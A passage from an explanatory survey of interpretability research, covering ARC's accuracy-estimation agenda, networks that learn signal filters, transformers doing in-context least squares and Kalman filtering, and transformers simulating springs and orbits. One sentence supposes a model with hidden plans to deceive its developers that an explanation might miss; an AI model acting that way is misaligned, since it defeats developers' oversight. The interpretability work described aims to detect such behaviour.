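ARC replied that Keane seemed close and asked for an estimate of the network's accuracy based on correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed ones. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step after the two largest numbers appear. Once these neurons are known, the remaining steps combine into a single linear calculation for each pair of positions.

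In another experiment, Keane set every number except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests that its errors on ordinary lists depend on the other eight numbers. An analysis based only on the two largest can explain how the network finds the right answer, but not why it fails on 4.7% of lists.

ARC has since made more progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that tracks averages, variances and higher-order correlations from layer to layer. For wide MLPs with random weights, it estimates the average output more accurately than sampling does with the same number of arithmetic operations. The comparison counts operations rather than running time, and a small share of the method's operations takes up most of that time.

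*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's post about the result, compares it to part of the base case in a proof by induction and says the next step, extending it to trained networks, will be much harder. The AlgZoo challenge also involves recurrent networks. ARC expects even random ones to be much harder than random MLPs, because they use the same weights at every step and so can develop more structure by chance. ARC has also launched a contest to improve its estimates for random MLPs, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

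### Is accuracy the right thing to explain?

ARC requires estimates for many different questions. If the network's accuracy were the only question, the explanation could simply state the right number, which someone can know without understanding the network. The network receives a second input, called the context, and the method has to estimate the average output for a context chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. If there are enough possible contexts, a list of all the answers would be longer than an explanation is allowed to be.

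This closes the loophole but doesn't make the explanation readable. In *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an outside researcher welcomes the clear goal but is not fully persuaded that an explanation is just whatever improves an estimate. ARC accepts that its explanations might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. It wants an algorithm to use them, and says "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

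ARC prefers estimates because they could reveal failures too rare to find by testing. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the probability of the disaster by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ tests. If we know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million tests in total, and multiply the results.

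*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also argues that an explanation built to account for a network's performance may leave out behaviour that doesn't affect performance, such as a model's hidden plans to deceive its developers. Including all such behaviour would make the explanation too large, so the method needs a way to pick out the behaviour that matters. In an earlier exchange about surprise accounting, ARC suggested first explaining the network's overall loss and then adjusting that explanation to focus on a particular rare behaviour, but this would help only with behaviour that someone had thought to ask about.

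Grading interpretability tools by how well they estimate a network's accuracy tests whether they account for the network's errors, which many other scores miss. But this measure gives no credit for correctly explaining only part of a network. ARC's description of five neurons in the 432-weight network scores nothing, although it tells a reader more about how the network finds the second-largest number than a perfect accuracy estimate would.

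## Do networks trained on signals rediscover filters and transforms?

Partial explanations can be easier to recognise in networks that process signals, such as sound recordings or readings from a scientific instrument. Engineers have studied the standard operations on signals for decades, so researchers can look for these operations in a network one layer at a time.

### Filters, estimates and their assumptions

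A filter weakens some of the waves that a Fourier transform finds in a signal. A low-pass filter removes fast waves, which are often mostly noise, and a notch filter removes a narrow band around one frequency. A notch at frequency zero removes the constant part of a signal, so a wave that swings between 4 and 6 becomes one that swings between −1 and 1.

A matched filter tests whether a recording contains an expected signal, called a template. It multiplies each value in the recording by the corresponding value in the template and adds up the results. With the template 1, −1, 1, −1, the recording 2, 0, 1, −1 scores 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4, while the recording 1, 1, 1, 1 scores 0. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a detection.

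Least squares estimates the weights in a linear formula from noisy examples, by choosing the weights that give the smallest total squared error.

The Kalman filter tracks a hidden state that changes over time. At each step it predicts the new state, then corrects the prediction using the latest measurement. Suppose it predicts a temperature of 20 degrees with an error variance of 4, and a thermometer with an error variance of 2 reads 26. The gain is 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, so the estimate moves two-thirds of the way towards the reading, to 24, and its error variance falls to (1 − 2/3) × 4 = 4/3. The filter's intermediates are the state estimate, the gain and the error variance (or an error covariance matrix, if the state has several parts).

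| Method | Conditions under which it is optimal |
|---|---|
| Matched filter | There is one possible signal, with a known shape and timing. The noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), independent from one sample to the next, and equally strong throughout. |
| Least squares | The output is a linear function of the inputs plus independent Gaussian noise of constant strength. Least squares is then the best unbiased estimate. |
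| Kalman filter | The state changes linearly, the measurements depend on it linearly, all the noise is Gaussian and independent over time, and the filter has the correct parameters. |

These conditions matter in practice. *Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network* (2026) compares a transformer with a Kalman filter whose parameters were estimated from data. On linear data with Gaussian noise, the transformer outperformed the filter with only one of ten seeds. When the measurements were nonlinear and non-Gaussian, it did 25% better than the filter.

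### Recovering distances from an oscillation

Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2019), in *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*, looked for filters in DEERNet, a network that estimates distances within protein molecules. Biologists attach two magnetic labels to each molecule, and the interaction between the labels makes a measured signal oscillate. The frequency depends on the inverse cube of the distance, so halving the distance makes the oscillation eight times as fast. A sample contains many molecules with different distances, and the instrument records their combined signal:

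Γ(t) = ∫ p(r) γ(r, t) dr

Here γ(r, t) is the signal from a pair of labels at distance r, and p(r) describes how common that distance is. The network has to recover p from Γ, which also contains noise and a non-oscillating background. This is hard because very different distributions can produce nearly the same signal, so a little noise can change the answer completely. Standard methods regularise the problem by adding an assumption, such as that p is smooth. DEERNet was trained on about 100,000 simulated signals and matched the best of these methods without being given a rule for regularising.

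The simplest version has two layers of weights. The first, W₁, turns 256 measurements into about 80 hidden values. An S-shaped function then limits the size of each value, and the second layer, W₂, turns the results into 256 points along the distance axis. A final function keeps the outputs positive.

The measurements are ordered by time and the outputs by distance, but the hidden units have no natural order. If we swap two hidden units along with their weights, the network's outputs stay the same. Because training starts from random weights, the hidden values can look like noise when plotted in the order the network stores them, even if they would form a simple curve in another order.

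Amey and colleagues therefore searched for a rotation P of the hidden values that makes them as smooth as possible across the whole training set X. They minimised

‖D P W₁ X‖²,

where D measures how sharply each hidden signal bends. For instance, the sequence 2, 0, 3, 1 has steps of −2, 3 and −2. The steps change by 5 and −5, so the total squared bending is 50. Putting the numbers in the order 0, 1, 2, 3 reduces it to 0. A rotation can also mix the values, not just reorder them. The researchers call this "descrambling".

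After descrambling, Amey and colleagues compared the first layer's input and output frequencies. The layer removed high-frequency noise and had a notch at frequency zero, which removed the baseline. It also shifted the remaining frequencies along a cubic curve. They interpret this as a correction for the cubic relationship between frequency and distance, so that halving the distance would double the frequency instead of multiplying it by eight.

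The second layer resembled a Fourier transform, mapping fast oscillations to short distances and slow ones to long distances. Singular value decomposition showed that it responded to slightly distorted sine waves and produced distorted Chebyshev polynomials, a family of curves that includes 2x² − 1 and 4x³ − 3x. The layer used only the simpler members of the family, which regularises the problem by limiting how jagged the output can be. The researchers don't know why the network uses Chebyshev polynomials in particular.

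### How much does the smoothness criterion build in?

The criterion itself produces some of the waves. For any signals, even random numbers, the rotation with the lowest score turns their strongest pattern of variation into a flat line, the next two into the slowest sine and cosine waves, the next two into waves twice as fast, and so on. So waves among the descrambled hidden values are weak evidence that training created them. Descrambling an untrained copy of the network would be a useful control.

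Other findings don't depend on the rotation. A rotation preserves a vector's length, so it can't affect how strongly the first layer responds to each input frequency. The noise filter and the notch must therefore be present in the original weights. So must the Chebyshev polynomials, because descrambling changes only the input side of the second layer. The frequency correction is less certain, because the rotation determines which output frequency each input frequency maps to.

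To check their interpretation, Amey and colleagues built a replica of the network, with two ordinary digital filters in place of the first layer and a single matrix in place of the second. On the example they show, the replica's output agreed reasonably well with the true distribution. On other signals, they sometimes had to adjust the filters to match the network's performance.

The replica shows that these operations are enough to do the task fairly well. It is weaker evidence that the network uses them, because the researchers calculated the matrix from known pairs of signals and distributions rather than from the network's weights, so it would have worked whatever the network had learned. The replica also leaves out the S-shaped function between the layers, which acts on each original hidden unit separately and so can't simply be applied to the rotated values. A stronger test would replace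 W₁ with the digital filters inside the network, or check whether the replica makes the same mistakes as the network.

Amey and colleagues also examined a three-layer version, whose middle layer reversed the phases of some waves but not others. They suggested that training had needed this layer to get between rotations and transformations that include a reflection, because no continuous path joins the two. They tested this by checking whether the determinant of the layer's matrix was negative, and it was. But swapping two hidden units reverses the sign of the determinant without changing what the network does, so this result doesn't support their explanation.

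The researchers needed a different criterion for a network that removes noise from speech, because its inputs were already frequencies and there was no reason to expect smooth hidden signals. They looked for a rotation that matched each hidden value to one input frequency as closely as possible. This revealed a gentle low-pass filter, but it accounted for only about half the size of the weight matrix. The rest seemed to average or cancel frequencies across neighbouring moments in time, and the researchers left the details to specialists.

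The researchers were uncomfortable with how much expertise they needed to recognise the operations in DEERNet. Descrambling made the patterns visible, but identifying them required knowledge of the physics and the standard filters.

### Filters learned from sound

Sorting hidden units gives an analyst less freedom than rotating them, because sorting can't turn noise into a wave. In *Neural Architectures Learning Fourier Transforms, Signal Processing and Much More*, Verma (2023) studied a network trained to identify the pitch of a 40-millisecond recording. The first layer had 2,048 units, each with one weight for each of the recording's 640 samples. Verma took the Fourier transform of each unit's weights and sorted the units by their strongest frequency.

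Many more of the network's units responded to low frequencies than to high ones, and the high-frequency units each covered a wider band. If the network had learned an ordinary Fourier transform, the sorted frequencies would have formed a straight line. A similar network trained to recognise types of sound spaced its frequencies differently. The ordinary transform treats all frequencies alike, so a network can do better by concentrating on the range that matters for its task.

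Some units contained sine waves that faded out towards the ends of the recording. Engineers apply the same kind of fading, called a window, before taking a Fourier transform of a short piece of sound. Other units looked like detectors for sudden noises. But Verma picked the nine examples by hand and identified them from their shapes, so they don't show how common such units are or what the network uses them for.

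In the second layer, the unit for each pitch gave large weights to first-layer units at multiples of that pitch. For a pitch of 100 Hz, these would be the units for 100, 200, 300 Hz and so on, where voices and musical instruments have most of their energy. Verma compares this to a comb filter, which lets through evenly spaced frequencies. A textbook comb filter does this by adding a delayed copy of the signal to itself, whereas the network gets a similar result by adding up the outputs of separate filters.

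### When a network should depart from the matched filter

A researcher can also start with a known filter and see how training changes it. Yan, Avagyan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Approach to Matched Filtering using Neural Networks*, did this in the search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space produced by events such as the merger of two black holes. A ripple's shape depends on the black holes' masses. Astronomers don't know these masses in advance, so they compare each recording with many templates and use the highest score.

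This procedure is exactly equivalent to a small neural network. Each row of the weight matrix is one template, so multiplying the matrix by the recording gives all the matched-filter scores, and a final step takes the maximum. Yan and colleagues also built a deeper version that finds the maximum using only ReLU units, through the identity

max(a, b) = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) + ReLU(a − b).

The network compares the scores in pairs, then compares the winners, as in a knockout tournament. Before training, both versions are compiled networks like those Tracr produces.

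But taking the highest score isn't optimal, even if the templates include every possible signal. Suppose the signal is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal probability, and the noise is Gaussian with a variance of 1. The recording (2, 0) has a highest score of 2, while (1.8, 1.8) has a highest score of only 1.8. The best rule instead compares how probable the recording is with and without a signal, which means averaging over the possible signals:

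½(e^(x₁ − ½) + e^(x₂ − ½))

This ratio is about 2.5 for (2, 0) and 3.7 for (1.8, 1.8), so the second recording is stronger evidence of a signal. Comparing only the highest scores gives the opposite ranking, because it means ignoring the other template in each recording.

If a rule that takes the maximum of several template scores classifies two recordings as noise, it must also classify their average as noise. The best rule for Gaussian noise also has this property, but the best rule for other kinds of noise, such as the noise in real detectors, may not. The deeper network can learn rules without this restriction.

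Yan and colleagues trained both networks on noise from LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, with simulated mergers added to some of the recordings. They compared the networks with the best results from matched filters that used 10,000 templates, although about 1,000 would have done almost as well. The trained networks missed fewer signals at the same false-alarm rate, and the deeper one did slightly better. Their advantage over the matched filters was significant at false-alarm rates above 0.005%, or one in 20,000 recordings.

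A tool that reports "a set of templates followed by a maximum" would be right about these networks before training but might be wrong afterwards. If graders used the textbook algorithm as ground truth for the trained networks, they could penalise a tool for correctly describing an improvement.

### Least squares inside a transformer

Transformers can also learn to estimate an unknown formula from examples in their input. Each input contains several pairs of numbers that follow a linear formula, then a new number, and the transformer has to predict the result for that number. The formula changes between inputs, while the weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning.

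In 2022, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues compared transformers' predictions on this task with those of textbook methods. One-layer transformers were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, a version of least squares that favours small weights, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares. Ridge regression can be the better choice when there are few examples. Its predictions are Bayes-optimal if the true weights and the noise both follow bell curves and its preference for small weights has the right strength.

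Different methods can reach the same least-squares answer. To solve 2w = 6, we can divide 6 by 2 to get 3. Gradient descent instead starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. Starting from 0 with a suitable step size, it gives 2.4, 2.88, 2.976 and so on. Once gradient descent is close enough to 3, only the intermediate values distinguish the two methods.

Akyürek and colleagues therefore used probes to look for intermediates. In their notation, X holds the example inputs and Y the outputs, and the exact solution for the weights is

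w = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

The later layers encoded both XᵀY and w nonlinearly. This suggests that the transformers were solving for the weights, but it does not show which method they used, because gradient descent from zero also uses XᵀY in its first step and both methods are ways to find w.

Two later papers study linear regression with a single input variable. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that a transformer without softmax in its attention mainly learned the exact formula, which involves a division, rather than gradient descent. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) shows how to write weights that compute the exact formula in a transformer with masked attention, though this doesn't prove that training will find them.

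Probing every layer can show whether a network improves its answer gradually. *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (2026) reports that, on a relative of least squares that fits curves, the predictions probes read from successive layers moved steadily towards the textbook answer. For probes retrained on a random transformer, the error stayed near its starting level. The trained transformer's own output layer, applied to the last few layers, gave predictions close to the probes'. The improvement therefore came from the transformer and not the probes, but iterative methods other than Richardson iteration would also produce steady improvement.

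Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, found a reason to doubt that standard transformers run gradient descent at all. They used problems without noise, in which more steps of gradient descent should keep reducing the error. Extra layers helped at first, but going from 32 layers to 64 made little difference. The best transformers had a squared error of about 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller.

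A 12-layer transformer was also tested on unusually large outputs. Multiplying all the outputs by 10 should multiply the estimated weights by 10, so the squared error of a fixed number of gradient-descent steps would grow by a factor of 100. The transformer's squared error grew by a factor of about 10⁸, so its learned algorithm agrees with least squares only on inputs like those in its training data.

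Part of the difficulty is that gradient descent requires multiplication, and Liu and colleagues proved that a single layer of ordinary attention can't square numbers exactly. They then trained networks of a different design to carry out one step of gradient descent. When applied repeatedly, these networks reached an error of about 10⁻¹³.

### Matching the Kalman filter

Least squares assumes that the unknown weights stay the same. If they change over time, the Kalman filter applies instead. In *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, Akram and Vikalo (2024) trained transformers to predict a system's next measurement, with a different random system in each input. They also proved that a transformer can in principle carry out the filter's calculations using multiplication, division and a few other operations.

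Researchers compared trained transformers with textbook methods by measuring the average squared difference between their predictions. A 32-layer transformer's predictions approached the Kalman filter's as the number of past measurements grew. On some systems, its predictions were closer to those of gradient descent when it had only a few measurements. On a nonlinear system, small transformers resembled gradient descent or ridge regression, while larger ones were closer to nonlinear relatives of the Kalman filter.

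The transformers received the system's parameters as part of their input. Leaving out the strength of the noise made little difference. Without any of the parameters, the transformers resembled gradient descent on systems with eight hidden variables but still approached the Kalman filter on systems with two.

These comparisons cover only the outputs, and a network can match the Kalman filter without following its steps. Suppose the state is expected to stay the same and the gain is always ½. The filter keeps one running estimate and moves it halfway to each new measurement. After many steps, the estimate is

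½ × latest + ¼ × previous + ⅛ × the one before + …

A transformer can attend to all the past measurements at once and calculate this sum directly. It would give the same predictions without computing the earlier estimates.

### Looking for the state estimate

Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, studied a network that multiplies the last few measurements and control inputs by one matrix to get a small hidden layer, then multiplies that layer by another matrix to predict future measurements. They proved that, with enough training data, the hidden layer of the best-fitting network approaches the Kalman filter's state estimate, up to a change of coordinates. This change is unavoidable because descriptions of the system's state that differ only in their coordinates predict the same measurements.

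In their experiments, a linear map from the hidden layer to the filter's estimate had an average R² of at least 0.998 for random systems, about 0.995 for a model of an underwater vehicle and 0.98 for a model of an aircraft. The lowest R² for any single part of the state was 0.82, for the aircraft.

A linear probe is more convincing here than usual. For the random systems, the network had to compress 50 input numbers into four hidden ones, so the probe could not have calculated the estimate from a copy of the inputs. All the network's predictions also pass through those four numbers, so it must use them. But the researchers chose a hidden layer the same size as the true state. When they compared different sizes, four hidden numbers gave the lowest average error, but seven did almost as well. The network also doesn't need to compute a gain or an error covariance for each input, because training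 can build their effects into its fixed weights. A tool that looked for the whole textbook algorithm would find the state estimate but not the steps that normally produce it.

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, looked for the Kalman filter's uncertainty as well as its estimate. When the noise has a fixed, known strength, the filter's error variance changes in the same way whatever the measurements are, so a probe could predict it just by working out how many steps have passed. They therefore varied the strength of the measurement noise between sequences without giving the network its value. The best method is then a weighted mixture of Kalman filters, one for each possible noise level, and its uncertainty depends on the measurements.

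Kalburge and Lengyel trained recurrent networks with 13 hidden units to estimate the state, then fitted probes to recover the full probability distribution that the best method would give. For comparison, they built a "copycat" that only stores the last 13 measurements. A powerful probe can calculate the distribution from these measurements, even though the copycat doesn't compute it. They use the term "readout fallacy" for concluding from such a probe that a network represents probabilities. To support that conclusion, they also required evidence that the network discards information the distribution doesn't need, which they tested by trying to recover old measurements from the hidden units.

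The trained networks estimated the state accurately but failed both tests. Probes recovered the distribution considerably less well from them than from the copycat, and the networks kept more information about old measurements than the best method needs. Both results got worse during training, and networks with only five hidden units showed the same pattern.

The requirement to discard information is strict, because a network could run the filter and still keep some old measurements. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore also use a weaker test, in which a linear probe only has to recover the distribution, but the networks didn't consistently pass that either. This may be because training rewarded accurate estimates and didn't require the networks to report uncertainty, so they may have learned a shortcut that adjusts to the noise without representing the whole distribution.

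An interchange intervention could test more directly whether a network uses the error variance. In the temperature example, the filter predicts 20 degrees with an error variance of 4, and a reading of 26 moves the estimate to 24. If we replace the variance with a value of 2 from another run, the gain becomes ½ and the new estimate should be 23. If the network's estimate stays at 24, either the site we changed doesn't hold the variance or the network gets its gain some other way.

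## Do networks that simulate physics use the laws of physics?

Physics gives an exact law for many moving systems, often a short equation that relates force to motion, but the law doesn't determine how to calculate the motion. The same equation can lead to a formula for the whole path, several step-by-step approximations, or a geometric description of the orbit. A network that predicts the motion could use any of these or none of them.

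### A mass on a spring

The distance x of a mass on a spring from its resting point obeys the harmonic oscillator equation

x″ + 2γx′ + ω₀²x = 0,

where x′ is the velocity and x″ the acceleration. The number ω₀ sets how fast the mass swings, and γ sets how quickly friction slows it down.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark trained 25 small transformers on simulated springs without friction in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024). Each input lists the spring's position and velocity at equally spaced moments, and the transformer has to predict the next pair. The frequency ω₀ and the time step Δt vary between series, so the transformer must infer what it needs from the earlier values.

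If s stands for the pair (x, v) of position and velocity, the equation becomes s′ = As, where A is a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−ω₀², −2γ). The researchers considered three textbook ways to get from one state to the next:

- A linear multistep method combines the rates of change at several recent moments.
- A Taylor expansion starts from the current state and adds the corrections AΔt s, (AΔt)²s/2, (AΔt)³s/6 and so on, stopping after a few terms.
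- The matrix exponential method multiplies the current state by e^(AΔt), the matrix that the Taylor expansion approaches as the number of terms grows. This is exact.

Suppose ω₀ and Δt are both 1, and the mass is at its furthest point, with x = 1 and v = 0. The methods then predict:

| Method | Intermediate | Next position | Next velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep (a common version with two moments) | AΔt | 0.58 | −1.23 |
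| Taylor expansion (up to the third power) | Powers of AΔt | 0.50 | −0.83 |
| Matrix exponential | e^(AΔt) | 0.54 | −0.84 |

### Four criteria

Kantamneni and colleagues first studied an easier task, in-context learning of the formula y = wx, to decide when a network uses an intermediate. The obvious intermediate is w, but a network doesn't need it. If the first pair is x = 2 and y = 6, and the new x is 5, we can divide 6 by 2 to get w = 3, then multiply by 5 to get 15. We can also divide 5 by 2 to get 2.5, then multiply by 6, which gives 15 without computing w.

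The researchers settled on four criteria:

1. A probe can recover the intermediate from the activations.
2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also make better predictions.
3. The intermediate explains nearly all the variation in some layer's activations. The researchers measure this with a "reverse probe", which predicts the activations from the intermediate.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

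They treat the first two criteria as correlational evidence, the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence. They count the third as causal because, they argue, a network is unlikely to have a whole set of activations for something it doesn't use. But this criterion involves no intervention. The inert gender neuron that Sutter and colleagues added to a language model would satisfy it, because gender fully explains the neuron's activation even though the rest of the model doesn't use it.

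The fourth criterion was hard to meet even for y = wx. The researchers used reverse probes to try to make 25 transformers behave as if w were always 0.5. This worked fully in four transformers, partly in five and not at all in 16. Some transformers seemed to encode w², which is the same for 0.5 and −0.5. After the intervention, their outputs matched a mixture of the two values.

### Which method do the spring networks use?

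For springs without friction, the matrix exponential scored highest on every criterion:

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Best R² of a probe | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 2. Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 3. Largest share of variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 4. Share of networks that beat guessing after the intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

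The last row uses a lower standard than the test with w = 0.5. When the researchers replaced a layer's activations with those a reverse probe predicted from the intermediate alone, 18 of the 25 transformers still did better than always guessing the average. In a more demanding test, they changed Δt or ω₀ before calculating the intermediate, to see whether the transformer would predict the motion of the altered spring. The matrix exponential again worked best in the two transformers they show.

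Probes alone would have given evidence for all three methods. The researchers think the transformers use only the matrix exponential, and that the other two methods show up because e^(AΔt) is a sum of powers of AΔt. To check this, they generated artificial activations from e^(AΔt) alone. Probes and reverse probes for the other two intermediates scored about as well on these as on the transformers' real activations.

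The result for the matrix exponential is similarly ambiguous. For any one spring, each state is the previous state multiplied by the same matrix. A network could therefore estimate the matrix's four entries by fitting them to earlier states, much as least squares does, without computing A or an exponential. Because the data here contain no noise, three consecutive states are normally enough. The fitted matrix would equal e^(AΔt), so the four criteria can't distinguish a network that uses the spring equation from one that has learned only that the motion is linear.

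The evidence was much weaker for motion with friction. The best probe for the matrix exponential reached an R² of only 0.54, barely above the multistep method's 0.51, and the three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues report no intervention score for this case. They suggest that the transformers may use a method they didn't test for, or that rough methods are good enough because the motion dies away. The intermediates did become harder to read later in each series, when there was less motion left to predict.

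The transformers trained only on springs that swing before they stop could also predict springs with so much friction that they never swing. A network that had learned the exact formula for the first kind, which contains sines and cosines, should have failed on the second, whose formula contains only exponentials. A numerical method or a matrix fitted to the earlier states works for both kinds.

### A transformer that predicts orbits but not forces

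In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Either account is enough to predict an orbit, but only Newton's gives the force.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. To find out whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, they developed the "inductive bias probe". Despite the name, this doesn't read anything from the activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others, and the method tests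 what a network tends to learn from a small amount of new data:

1. The researchers choose the quantities that make up the true state. For planets these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They create many small datasets. In each one, the output is a different function of the state.
3. They fine-tune the network on each dataset separately, which means training it a little further.
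4. They compare the resulting predictions on new inputs. Inputs with the same state should get the same prediction, whatever the dataset, and inputs with different states should often get different ones.

The simplest example in the paper is a marker that moves along a line of five positions. It starts at position 1, and each input is a sequence of moves: left, right or stay. The sequences "right, left" and "stay, stay" both end at position 1. Each dataset labels every position 0 or 1 at random. If the network generalises by position, it should give both sequences the same label, even if only one of them was in the dataset. One score measures how consistently the network does this. A second measures how well it separates sequences that end at different positions, because a network that always answered 0 would get a perfect score on the first.

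A transformer trained to predict the next move always chose a legal one, but scored only 0.48 for consistency and 0.68 for separation, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. Experiments with the board game Othello suggest a possible reason. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board from the moves often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. Predicting the next move doesn't require knowing the whole board, so training may not have led the networks to keep track of all of it.

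For planets, the outputs are continuous, so Vafa and colleagues measured the similarity of two inputs by

−average of (prediction for input 1 − prediction for input 2)²,

taken over 100 datasets. They compared the result with that of an "oracle", a model that receives the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with similar states.

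They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from the oracle's predictions.

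These formulas don't describe anything the transformer computes. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when there is no simple law to find, so the nonsensical formulas show only that the predictions don't follow Newton's law. The comparison with the oracle may also be unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its orbit hardly depends on that mass, because a heavier planet needs proportionally more force to follow the same path. The oracle receives the masses, while the transformer receives only positions and may be unable to infer the masses from them.

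Fine-tuning also changes the network under test. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that invasive adaptation corrupts the physics a network has learned. Vafa and colleagues chose fine-tuning because people use such models by adapting them to new tasks. For that purpose, it matters little whether the activations encoded the force if the fine-tuned model can't use it.

### Kepler or Newton?

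In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) searched the transformer's design for the cause of the failure and found three problems.

The transformer received positions as symbols instead of numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so the vectors did not initially show which bins were close together. After training, a linear probe could recover a bin's position from its vector with an R² of only about 0.86. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit using the recovered positions, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Calculating a force requires a distance, which is hard to get from positions this inaccurate.

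The bins are also wide. The coordinates span 100 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, so each bin covers about 2.1 million kilometres. Suppose we want to calculate the sun's pull from three positions of the Earth, observed a week apart. Without the pull, the positions would be evenly spaced on a straight line. The pull moves the last one by about 2.2 million kilometres, or roughly one bin, so rounding could hide most of the effect.

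In experiments with simple waves, the error of the map grew with the number of bins in the vocabulary and shrank with the amount of data. According to the fitted formula, an equally good map with ten times as many bins would need about 14 times as much data.

The alternative is to use the coordinates directly as numbers, but then small errors build up when the transformer predicts many steps in a row, and the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the transformer learned to recover from errors. With the right amount of noise, numbers gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

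Even then, the transformer did not clearly represent forces. The remaining problem was how much of the past it could see. Under Newton's law, the next position depends only on the two most recent ones, approximately as

next position = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt².

A transformer that sees 100 positions has another option, which is to work out the ellipse and continue along it. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers with different context lengths, meaning the number of past positions they can see, and fitted linear probes for both kinds of quantity:

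| What the probe looks for | Context length 2 | Context length 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | R² ≈ 0.999 | R² ≈ 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | R² ≈ 0.9 | R² ≈ 0.998 |

The researchers conclude that a short context leads to a Newtonian solution and a long context to a Keplerian one. The Keplerian transformers also predicted orbits more accurately, which the researchers attribute to lower sensitivity to noise.

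The probes leave some doubt about this. A researcher who tested only for forces might have seen an R² of 0.9 and called the long-context transformer Newtonian. The two sets of quantities are also closely related. The planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and its position alone determines the force, because every simulated sun had the same strength. An intervention could help show which set the transformer uses. For instance, if the long-context transformer uses the ellipse, replacing it with one from another orbit should make the predicted planet follow the new ellipse.

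The two papers also test networks for different things. A transformer can encode force in a readable form and still fail when fine-tuned to predict forces in unfamiliar solar systems. Liu and colleagues do not report testing their short-context transformers with the inductive bias probe.

### Recovering a finite-difference formula

Many physical laws are partial differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes in both space and time. Computers usually solve them approximately, by dividing space into a grid and time into short steps. For heat spreading along a rod, a standard formula for the new value at point i is

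new uᵢ = uᵢ + C(uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁),

where C depends on the material, the grid and the time step. The numbers 1, −2, 1 are called the stencil.

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every point of a grid, so its simplest version has exactly this form. *An Interpretable Convolutional Neural Network Framework for Fluid Dynamics* (Agyei-Baah, Rahman and Smith, 2026) trained a network with one layer and only three weights on the output of such a solver. The equation was the same as for heat, but it described a fluid between two walls, one of them moving. After dividing by C and leaving out the uᵢ term, the learned weights were 1.00003, −1.99997 and 1.00003. The algorithm can be read directly from these weights, so no interpretability tool is necessary. The network also gave the right flow when the researchers swapped the walls or made one of them oscillate.

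The weights changed with the training data. When Agyei-Baah and colleagues used the exact solution for the same flow, the network learned 1.097, −2.199 and 1.094. In that flow the wall starts moving suddenly, which a three-point formula can't approximate accurately, and the weights seem to compensate. This network was more accurate than the standard stencil soon after the start but less accurate later. When the wall started smoothly, the weights were 0.99, −1.98 and 0.99.

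In one case, the data did not determine the weights at all. Both walls stood still, and the flow was a single sine wave that slowly died away. Four training runs gave four different results, including 0.14, −0.38, 0.15 and −0.04, −0.03, −0.04. The reason is that, in this wave, the two neighbours of any point always add up to about 1.892 times the value at the point. If the weights are w₋₁, w₀ and w₁, and the outer two are nearly equal, only the combination

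w₀ + 0.946(w₋₁ + w₁)

affects the predictions. It comes to about −0.11 for the standard stencil and for both of these learned ones. The networks agree on this wave but would disagree on waves of other lengths. Adding a penalty to the training for breaking the known rules of the stencil brought the weights back to 1, −2, 1.

### Copying the solver's mistakes

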